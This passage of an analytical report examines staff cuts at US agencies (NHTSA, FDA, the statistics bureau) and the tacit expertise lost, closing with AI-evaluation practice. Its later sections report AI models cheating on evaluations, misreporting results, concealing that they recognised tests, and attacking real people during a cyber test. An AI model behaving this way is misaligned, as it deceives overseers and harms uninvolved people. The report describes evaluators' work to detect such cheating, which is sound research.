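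The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lost about 10% of its staff in February 2025, reportedly including half of a small team that oversees self-driving cars, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the government's cost-cutting drive, and NHTSA regulates his car company, Tesla. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in February 2026 that NHTSA's Office of Automation had fallen to four people at one point in 2025, in remarks the committee published. Cantwell opposed the cuts, and the office may have more staff now.

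Many more employees then took financial incentives to leave the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) puts its active staff at 554 in January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024. As at NIST, funding fell much less than headcount. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NHTSA about 8% less than the year before and $23 million less than the $1.6 billion the administration had requested.

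NHTSA now has 554 employees, roughly 10% fewer than before the Biden administration expanded it. When the cuts began in February 2025, a spokesman defended them by saying that the administration had enlarged the agency by 30% and that it was "still considerably larger" than four years earlier (Fortune, 2025). This was a fair point at the time. NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, so growth of 30% implies that it started from about 620, although the 805 and 554 counts may not define an employee in quite the same way.

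Jonathan Morrison, who became NHTSA's administrator in September 2025, insisted before his confirmation that the agency would lose no oversight capacity, according to Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*. Some evidence supports him. The law firm Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put the first of its Cybercabs, which lack a conventional steering wheel and pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

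However, investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, and the number opened doesn't show how thoroughly a smaller staff can finish them. NHTSA opened the Cybercab inquiry promptly, but Tesla had told the agency about the cars, so the case doesn't show whether NHTSA can find a problem that nobody has pointed out.

NHTSA was also slow long before 2025. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all of them late. In 2020 GAO warned that the Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent, would probably continue to lack some of the skills it needs to oversee automated technology. In June, GAO (2026) still listed workforce gaps among its priorities for the department, along with plans for introducing automated vehicles safely.

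NHTSA is still writing rules for automated cars. Several of its proposals would adapt older standards, such as those for lights and windshield wipers, to vehicles without manual controls. In July 2026 it was also working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Cantwell argues that fewer resources mean less enforcement. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have linked a specific missed defect in an automated car to the staff losses.

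### Medical devices and the newest employees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software that analyses medical scans. In February 2025 it dismissed many employees, telling them that their skills did not fit the agency's needs. About a week later, it began asking some of them to come back. *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices* (Perrone, 2025) cites former officials who estimated that the agency had dismissed roughly 700 people, including more than 220 from the device centre, or about 10% of that centre's staff.

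AI reviewers were among those who returned. SC Media, citing The New York Times, mentions a dozen employees who approve AI software for medical use. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*, citing STAT, reports that the digital health office got back two of the three people it had lost. This round therefore seems to have permanently removed few AI reviewers. Some staff had already handed in their laptops and badges, and MedTech Dive said it was unclear whether the disruption would delay companies' applications.

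The recall doesn't show how many AI reviewers the FDA kept after that month, because the health department, which includes the FDA, dismissed thousands more people on 1 April 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. admitted within days that some of those cuts were mistakes (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2025).

AdvaMed, the powerful trade association of the companies whose products the device reviewers assess, publicly demanded the reviewers back. Industry fees supplied more than half of the device programme's $791 million budget in 2024, and in return the FDA commits to reviewing applications quickly. AdvaMed's lobbying was probably the deciding factor in the reversal. Fees alone can't explain it, because the FDA's tobacco centre is funded entirely by industry fees and there was no similar effort to recall the 100 or so people it lost. NHTSA is less likely to get such help from carmakers,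 since they certify their own vehicles, as Tesla did with the Cybercab, and don't need approval before they start selling.

AI specialists were vulnerable to the February dismissals because, as in NIST's plan, the government mostly chose people on probation, which usually covers the first one or two years in a job. AdvaMed's chief executive, Scott Whitaker, said the FDA had recently hired many of the dismissed staff to keep up with AI and brain-computer interfaces.

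The same rule threatened a wider recruitment effort. President Biden's "AI Talent Surge" had brought 250 AI practitioners into the federal government by October 2024, and officials planned to hire more than 500 more by September 2025. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order behind the surge. A month later, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described the surge as "in jeopardy" and warned that job insecurity would put off future applicants. Frazier was writing about NIST's dismissal plan, most of which never went ahead. Many of the surge's recruits would still have been on probation, but there seems to be no published count of how many lost their jobs.

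### The case for the cuts

The administration argued that the agencies cost too much, duplicated one another and had drifted from their proper missions. It accused NIST of drift, objecting in the budget proposal to grants for environmental research that it said advanced "a radical climate agenda". In its 2026 budget request, the White House criticised CISA for offices that it said duplicated state and federal programmes, and for work on misinformation that it regarded as censorship. NHTSA's spokesman described the agency's reductions as "modest efficiencies" after years of growth.

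Some of the staff losses are reasonable. An agency can have too many programmes, and NIST's encryption reviewers cut their backlog while losing colleagues. Hawes thinks automation could take over more of their work, although he doubts they can cut the backlog much further at current staffing. CISA is recruiting for a narrower purpose. It has also begun a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). If the review ends programmes that nobody needs, CISA could do its main job with fewer people than it had in 2024.

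The cost argument is weakest at the FDA, because company fees pay for much of the work, so dismissing reviewers saves taxpayers little. The White House then weakened the duplication argument by creating a new force to deal with infrastructure operators, which was already CISA's job. The complaint that climate grants show mission drift has nothing to do with NIST's security or AI work.

Frazier considers another defence of the cuts, that removing cautious officials would help AI advance faster. He replies that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set, so replacing its staff would do little to change policy. The methods used to cut staff were also too indiscriminate to serve any of these aims. Dismissing people on probation removes the newest employees, and offering money to leave removes whoever wants to go, whether they worked on climate grants or on testing AI.

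## What happens to official statistics when a statistical office is cut?

Outsiders can count the people who left NHTSA or CISA, but mostly have to guess how much less those agencies now know. Statistical offices are easier to assess because they publish their response rates, sampling errors and the share of figures they had to estimate. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the country's inflation and jobs figures, the national headline numbers have mostly remained reliable, but the figures for particular places, products and groups of people have suffered more. This matters for AI oversight because AI's effect on jobs would probably show up first in small groups, such as young programmers.

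### Fewer people and fewer prices

BLS staffing fell by 20.5%, from 2,321 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). Its budget fell by less than 4% after inflation over those two years, so staffing shrank much faster than funding, as it did at NIST and NHTSA. Since fiscal 2009, though, the BLS budget has lost about a fifth of its purchasing power.

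Measuring inflation takes a lot of labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects roughly 100,000 prices and 8,000 rents a month for the Consumer Price Index (CPI), mostly by visit or phone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). In April 2025 the BLS stopped collecting them in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. It also suspended an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas, according to its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025).

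The BLS blamed the reductions on a staffing shortage and tied them to the government's hiring freeze in an email to economists reported by Fortune (2025). The agency also stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes, which track what businesses charge, and is moving its state-level survey of job openings from monthly to annual publication.

To find out how much the three cities mattered, the BLS recalculated inflation from January 2019 to May 2025 without their prices. On average, the simulated 12-month rate differed from the published one by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Rounded to one decimal place, as the BLS publishes them, the two rates matched in 52 of 77 months and differed by 0.1 percentage points in the other 25.

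This result is only somewhat reassuring about national inflation, because the simulation covered the three cities but not the 15% cut everywhere else, which presumably removed many more prices. The BLS also said it had not measured the effect on indexes for individual places or products.

### How imputation fills the gaps

When a price is missing, the BLS uses imputation, which means filling the gap with an estimate taken from similar cases. The CPI consists of 7,776 basic indexes, one for every combination of 243 items and 32 areas, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* sets out in the agency's handbook of methods. The system estimates how much a missing price has changed since the last time somebody collected it. Suppose that a shop's laptop cost $1,000 last month and nobody has priced it this month. In most cases, the system works through these sources in order:

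1. **Home cell.** The system looks for prices of the same kind of item in the same city. If other computers there rose by 2%, it enters $1,020.
2. **Different cell.** If it finds no usable prices there, it borrows the change from the same item in other areas or from related items in the same area, a definition that Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) credits to the BLS. If computers elsewhere fell by 1%, it enters $990.
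3. **Carry forward.** If that fails too, it repeats the last price, $1,000.

In February 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) drew 9% of its imputed prices from a different cell. The share rose to 32% in July and 36% in August, then the highest in data going back to 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). It has stayed high since, at 40% in December 2025 and 38% in October 2026, according to the BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026).

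These are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices. If one price in ten were missing, a 38% share would mean about 4% of all prices came from a different cell. Some commentary on the CPI wrongly suggests that the government is making up a third of its inflation data.

A cut of about 15% could have such a large effect because many cells contain very few prices. Suppose a cell has three prices, and the agency manages to collect each one four times out of five. When one is missing, the chance that the other two are also missing is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the agency drops one of the three from the sample, only one other price is left to fall back on, and the chance that it is missing too is 20%. This simplified example shows how a modest cut to the sample can multiply the number of empty cells.

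Borrowing from a different cell works well when prices move together, but not when something unusual happens in one place. Suppose new data centres push up electricity prices in one area by 10%, while prices elsewhere rise by 2%. The more the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) fills gaps in that area with price changes from elsewhere, the further its local estimate will drift from 10% towards 2%. Readers would see a complete series and have no reason to suspect a problem. Smaller samples also make local indexes more volatile, as the BLS warned in its *Notice of CPI collection reductions* (2025), so people will sometimes see local changes that aren't real.

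### A month without data

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the BLS collected no survey prices for October. It also never produced an unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). With no October prices from anywhere to fill the gaps, the imputation system carried old prices forward.

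The BLS divides its sample of rental homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, so it had last surveyed the October panel in April. It reused that panel's April rents for October, and the rent index showed no change for the month, which was very unlikely to be true.

Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics later calculated what several other methods would have shown. One assumed that rents changed in October as they did in November, and another extended the October panel's past trend. Official rent inflation for the 12 months to March 2026 was 2.56%, while the alternatives ranged from 2.81% to 3.11%. In April the BLS surveyed the missing panel again, and all the estimates converged at about 2.8%.

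The official series therefore shows rent inflation rising from 2.56% in March to 2.79% in April, while every alternative shows it flat or falling. The BLS had said in advance that the April figure would be atypical, so careful readers could allow for it, but someone glancing at a chart would have got the direction wrong.

The agency had practical reasons for keeping a method it knew was poor. Its software had no tested alternative, and changing the method would have required a public comment period. It also worried that a last-minute judgement could look like manipulation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. The worry was understandable in November 2025, three months after the president accused the agency's head of rigging its numbers.

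Some effects of the shutdown will last longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects its survey of household spending to contain about 66% fewer reported purchases for August and September 2025, and 33% fewer for July and October. That survey determines how much weight each product gets in the CPI.

### The dismissal of the commissioner

In August 2025 Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a report showed weak job growth and large downward revisions for the two previous months. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures.

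Large revisions are an ordinary result of publishing quickly. According to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, the payroll survey behind the monthly jobs figure covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and the BLS generally has 9 to 16 days to collect their answers before it prepares a first estimate. It then accepts late answers for another six weeks and corrects the figure. An agency could avoid revisions by publishing later, but that would delay news of a downturn.

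There is still no evidence that anyone manipulated the data, before or after the dismissal. The BLS has since reported job losses in several months. On 7 August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as the new commissioner by 51 votes to 47, it published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. So the BLS can still publish unwelcome findings about its main subject, but CAISI no longer can.

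Matsumoto has worked at the BLS since 2015, and private economists welcomed his appointment. He promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, still fears that the administration will move statistical staff into a new job category with weaker protection against dismissal. A June 2026 order put some statisticians in the White House budget office into that category but did not name the BLS.

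The agency is also hiring again, but in July 2026, 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant and most of the jobs it had advertised were entry-level. The imputation figures for October suggest that price collection had not recovered by then.

### Falling response and bad management

The BLS would have some of its problems even with a full staff. The Current Population Survey, the household survey that produces the unemployment rate, had a record low response rate of 64% in November 2025, a point below the worst month of the pandemic. The shutdown may have contributed, since interviewing had just resumed, but response rates have been falling for years in all household surveys. The Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, also has to make more attempts to reach people, and labour and travel cost more, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current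 Population Survey* (2026).

The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* blames government cuts for undermining the BLS but acknowledges that response to one of the bureau's key surveys was already declining. An office with enough money can respond to such a decline by hiring more interviewers or drawing a larger sample, but the BLS has lost the means to do this just as the need has grown. The two statistical agencies have been redesigning the household survey since 2023, well before the current cuts.

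Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had a worse failure without staff losses on the American scale. The response rate for its Labour Force Survey, which supplies the UK's unemployment rate, fell from roughly 40% before the pandemic to about 17% by the third quarter of 2023. That October the ONS suspended its estimates from the survey and used substitutes built from tax records and benefit claims. It resumed publishing survey estimates in February 2024, with warnings about their quality.

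The pandemic explains part of the collapse, because interviewers stopped visiting homes and had trouble reaching people by phone. But in the summer of 2023 the ONS also withdrew the extra sample it had added to the survey during the pandemic, even though the mostly online survey it was building as a replacement wasn't ready.

Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the office in 2025 and concluded that most of its problems with economic statistics came from its own choices. Its leaders had been more interested in new and ambitious projects than in the routine work of running core surveys. He also criticised weak planning and budgeting, and senior managers' reluctance to hear bad news. A bigger budget might have reduced these problems, but managers who don't want to hear that a survey is failing are unlikely to spend the money on fixing it.

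To repair the survey, the ONS brought back home visits, enlarged the sample, recruited interviewers and raised payments to respondents. Following Devereux's advice, the government also split the top job, so that a permanent secretary runs the organisation and the national statistician can concentrate on statistics. The survey recovered slowly, and by early 2025 only about a fifth of households were responding. The ONS had by then warned that the replacement survey might not be ready until 2027.

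The hiring freeze and staff departures caused the BLS to lose price data, and the shutdown caused the gap in its October data. Survey response rates have been falling more gradually, and cuts make that problem harder to fix. In Britain, a similar decline became a crisis because of poor management.

### How small a change can a survey detect?

A smaller sample makes estimates less precise, and the effect is much larger for small groups than for the whole population. Suppose a survey includes 400 people from one group, such as recent graduates who have or are looking for computing jobs, and 4.5% of them are unemployed. For a simple random sample, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the unemployment rate and n is the number of people. Here it is √(0.045 × 0.955 / 400), or 1.04 percentage points.

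To detect a change, the office has to compare two such estimates, and both contain errors. If the samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single estimate, or 1.47 points. Statisticians usually call a change significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 2.9 points here. The group's estimated unemployment rate would have to rise from 4.5% to 7.4% before anyone could be reasonably confident that the true rate had risen at all.

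Even that is optimistic, because if the true rise were exactly 2.9 points, random error would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. The true rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected.

| People in the group | Standard error of the rate | Smallest significant change | True change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.04 points | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
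| 200 | 1.47 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

Halving a survey's sample raises the smallest change it can reliably detect by about 41%, though real surveys are more complicated. The Current Population Survey interviews the same households in several months, which makes changes easier to detect, but it also samples homes in clusters, which usually makes estimates less precise. Analysts can pool many months to get a larger sample, but they then learn about a change later.

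The calculation also leaves out the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. Suppose 4% of people who answer are unemployed, and 6% of those who don't. With a 64% response rate, the true unemployment rate is 4.7%, but the survey estimate is 4%. With a 17% response rate, as in Britain in 2023, the true rate is 5.7% and the estimate is still 4%. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error. Statistical offices can correct only for differences they know about, such as age and region.

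### Official and private data on AI and jobs

Each official survey captures part of AI's effect on work. The payroll survey shows which industries are gaining and losing jobs, but it doesn't record workers' occupations or ages, so it can't show what is happening to young programmers. It is also slow to include new businesses. A new firm's tax records reach the BLS's sampling list 7 to 9 months late, and the BLS takes at least a year in all to start collecting data from the firm. Until then the BLS has to estimate the firm's jobs, which could matter if AI changes how many people a start-up hires.

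The household survey does record occupation and age, and researchers can download its anonymised records. But it has the small-sample problem described above. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never found work as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, official unemployment rates by occupation will miss much of the effect.

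The main official source on AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and surveys a portion of them every two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) used it to estimate that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. No private survey comes close to that coverage. But the survey counts a company where one person tries a chatbot the same as one that has automated a department.

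The reported share of businesses using AI also depends heavily on the question's wording. The survey originally asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 17%. Presumably most of the increase was AI use the old question had missed. Because the bureau publishes its questions, anyone can see that the wording changed and allow for it.

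The Bureau of Economic Analysis has discontinued its digital economy accounts for lack of money, but the Energy Information Administration is running pilot surveys of data centres in ten states, as Pierson and colleagues report.

Private payroll records can show much finer detail. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering several million workers a month. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared how employment in them changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole company, such as falling sales, so the result doesn't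 just reflect trouble at technology firms.

This is probably the best early evidence that AI was reducing work for beginners, and an official survey would have struggled to find it. But outsiders can't download ADP's records to check the result, and ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers. The researchers kept only firms that were present throughout the period, which keeps customer turnover from distorting the trend but leaves out new firms. When someone disappears from the records, the data don't show whether they are unemployed, studying or working for a company that uses another payroll provider. A rise in interest rates in 2022 could also have reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations more than other hiring within the same company.

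In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab used the official household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet was spreading, and some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. They found no sign of disruption across the labour market as a whole.

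The two studies can both be right. If young workers in exposed occupations held 2% of all jobs, a 13% fall among them would remove about a quarter of one percent of all jobs, which would hardly show in the national mix. The Yale result is good evidence against a large, economy-wide shock up to mid-2025, but weak evidence about beginners. Both studies are more than a year old, and the models have become far more capable since, so neither is strong evidence about the labour market of late 2026.

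AI companies have usage data that payroll firms and governments lack. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, matched more than four million conversations with the company's model Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The study classed 57% of the use as helping a person with a task and 43% as doing the task for them.

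Anthropic published the totals, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check how it sorted them. It used Claude, which protects users' privacy but makes any systematic error by the model hard for outsiders to find. The study covers only one company's customers, and a conversation about a work task could come from a student. It also cannot show whether anyone lost a job, since a person who was never hired does not appear in the chat records. Anthropic chooses what to release and when, which is a general problem with industry data.

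Researchers who use private data still need official statistics. Anthropic's study relies on the government's list of occupational tasks, and ADP uses the BLS's near-complete count of jobs, drawn from tax records, to make its own monthly employment estimate representative of the country.

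## What expertise leaves with the staff, and can it be replaced?

Although the Bureau of Labor Statistics can publish the share of prices it had to estimate, no agency publishes a count of the skills it has lost. Many of those skills are tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, so an agency may not notice that it has lost one until it next needs it.

### Lasers and warheads

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem among physicists building a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited people with a working laser, telephoned them, or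 taken on somebody from their team.

The experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the recipients found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

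Secrecy explains some of the failures. The laboratories were competing, and some physicists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss something important. But one group couldn't get what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser to work, and had no idea why. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay that missing tacit knowledge also explains, at least partly. Western researchers took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy.

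When the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed to make more Fogbank, a material used in the W76 submarine warhead, it had kept few records from when it last made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

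Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. NNSA knew in 2000 that it no longer had the expertise, and it planned two years of practice runs in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA had also shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

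The same audit found that people who were supposed to check NNSA's work lacked expertise. Air Force officials said that their officer responsible for reviewing the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, lacked the technical and managerial skill to do so. As a result, the Air Force raised no concerns about missing tests until NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. The Air Force then required more tests, but NNSA would complete them only after the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile. This is a closer parallel to AI oversight than Fogbank is, because the Air Force still had an officer in the post and the gap would not have appeared in the paperwork.

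### What an AI evaluator knows

Elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do, depends on many small choices about the test. In some of its cyber tests, UK AISI gives models internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switches off the developer's filters. These conditions bring out more of a model's ability, but they are dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents in one such test took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work by October. Another institute can copy the new controls, but the staff who dealt with the incident presumably also have a better sense of which harmless-looking test designs could go wrong.

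Evaluators then have to read transcripts, which record everything a model wrote and did during a test, to tell real ability from a lucky or dishonest solution. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that some models had looked up the answers online. Others had crashed a server by overloading it, when the task was to exploit a particular security flaw. On one cyber benchmark, at least 4.8% of the transcripts contained a success achieved this way. On two others, CAISI found each kind of cheating in 0.3% of transcripts or fewer. Such small shares barely change an average score, but they can matter a lot on the hardest tasks, where a model may succeed only once or twice.

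Deciding what counts as cheating on an evaluation takes knowledge of the field. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI explains that it had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, but later decided that downloading the software's source code was fair because human researchers often do that.

Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading the transcript. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In that study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, which delays its results.

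Quick reading can mislead even a specialist. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and concluding from the model's explanations that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### When a model suspects a test

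Test results are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test, and models often don't disclose that they have done so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always change their behaviour in the same way. peralice took one task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only that task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

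*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. These results are easier to reconcile with peralice's than they seem, because peralice's added line hinted at the purpose of the test.

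An evaluator therefore can't just apply a standard correction for test awareness. Somebody has to work out what the model thought the test was about, and the model's own reasoning may be a poor guide. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated UK AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

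Experienced people still disagree about these cases. UK AISI and Anthropic reached different views on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Experience alone may not settle such questions. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words.

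Evaluators also need to know whom to call at a developer. NIST says CAISI is meant to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and a good contact can explain in minutes whether a strange result comes from the model or from a faulty connection. UK AISI can switch off developers' filters because the developers trust it as a testing partner. A new official can inherit the phone numbers but may not get equally frank answers. The official may also not know which questions to ask, just as some of the visiting laser physicists didn't. Nobody seems to have measured the value of these relationships.

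### How much can be written down?

Much of this knowledge is tacit only because the field is young, and evaluators have begun to write it down. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper by CAISI, UK AISI and others that sets out, step by step, how to build and check tools for reviewing transcripts. UK AISI has also helped to build free software for this work. NIST's draft guide to uplift studies is open for public comment until 22 February.

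AI models already do much of the transcript reading at CAISI, which has run too many tests for its staff to read every transcript. CAISI gives each one to several AI reviewers, along with a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). A newcomer with this tool can probably catch most of the tricks that CAISI's staff learned to spot by reading transcripts by hand.

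But the tool depended on human judgement. Staff checked what early versions flagged, rewrote unclear rules, and found that the AI reviewers were much more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Staff also checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. New models may cheat in ways that aren't on the list, so somebody will have to keep doing this work.

Evaluators, like the laser physicists, can leave out a detail because they don't realise it matters. CAISI had been running a well-known coding test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, which makes scores hard to compare. It discovered this from transcripts the others had posted, because the test's documentation didn't make clear which setup was right.

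### Turnover at constant headcount

Suppose an office always has 100 staff and fills every vacancy immediately. Let q be the year's departures divided by the headcount, and suppose everyone is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a given person stays for another t years is e^(−qt). Today's staff with more than two years' service are the people who were there two years ago and stayed, so their share is e^(−2q).

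With 10% turnover, this is e^(−0.2), or 82%. With 35% turnover, it is e^(−0.7), or 50%. (The formula counts replacements who leave within the same year. If 35% of the people present each January had gone by December, the share would be 0.65², or 42%.)

| Yearly turnover | Staff with over two years' service | Chance that a team of three has nobody with over two years' service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.6% |
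| 20% | 67% | 4% |
| 35% | 50% | 13% |
| 50% | 37% | 25% |

The headcount is 100 in every row, so these four offices would look identical in a budget report that lists filled posts. The last column matters more for AI testing, because specialist teams are small. When turnover rises from 10% to 35%, the office loses about two-fifths of its experienced staff, but a team of three becomes about 20 times as likely to have no experienced members.

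People don't leave at random. The departures from NIST in 2025 included recent hires and a division chief with two decades of service, whose departure probably took away more expertise than those of several recent hires. The share of experienced staff can also mislead when an institute is growing. If it doubles in size over two years and nobody leaves, only half its staff will have over two years' service, yet it has lost no knowledge. The number of experienced people is a better measure than their share, but agencies rarely publish either.

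### Evidence from Brazilian schools

The model shows how quickly experience disappears but not how much worse the work gets. Some of the best causal evidence on that comes from Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many municipal employees. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the governing party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

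Where a new party took over, more school staff were new and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Schools in the same places but not run by the municipality showed no such effect, so general disruption of local life can't easily explain the result. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

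In a working paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same three economists found that a change of party raised the share of new municipal employees by 11 percentage points while the total number of employees grew. Headcount would have been badly misleading here, because someone who looked only at the payroll might have expected services to improve.

The effect is real but modest, and it can't be applied directly to a technical agency. New mayors may choose staff for their loyalty, so some of the damage may come from weaker recruits rather than lost experience. A change of party can also bring new school policies. Both would make the Brazilian figure too high as an estimate for a body like CAISI, at least while it hires on merit. But the figure could also be too low, because a new teacher has many experienced teachers to learn from, while few people anywhere have tested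 a frontier model with its safeguards removed. Turnover probably does some harm even when an agency fills every post, but how much it does in AI testing is unknown.

### Do newcomers bring fresher skills?

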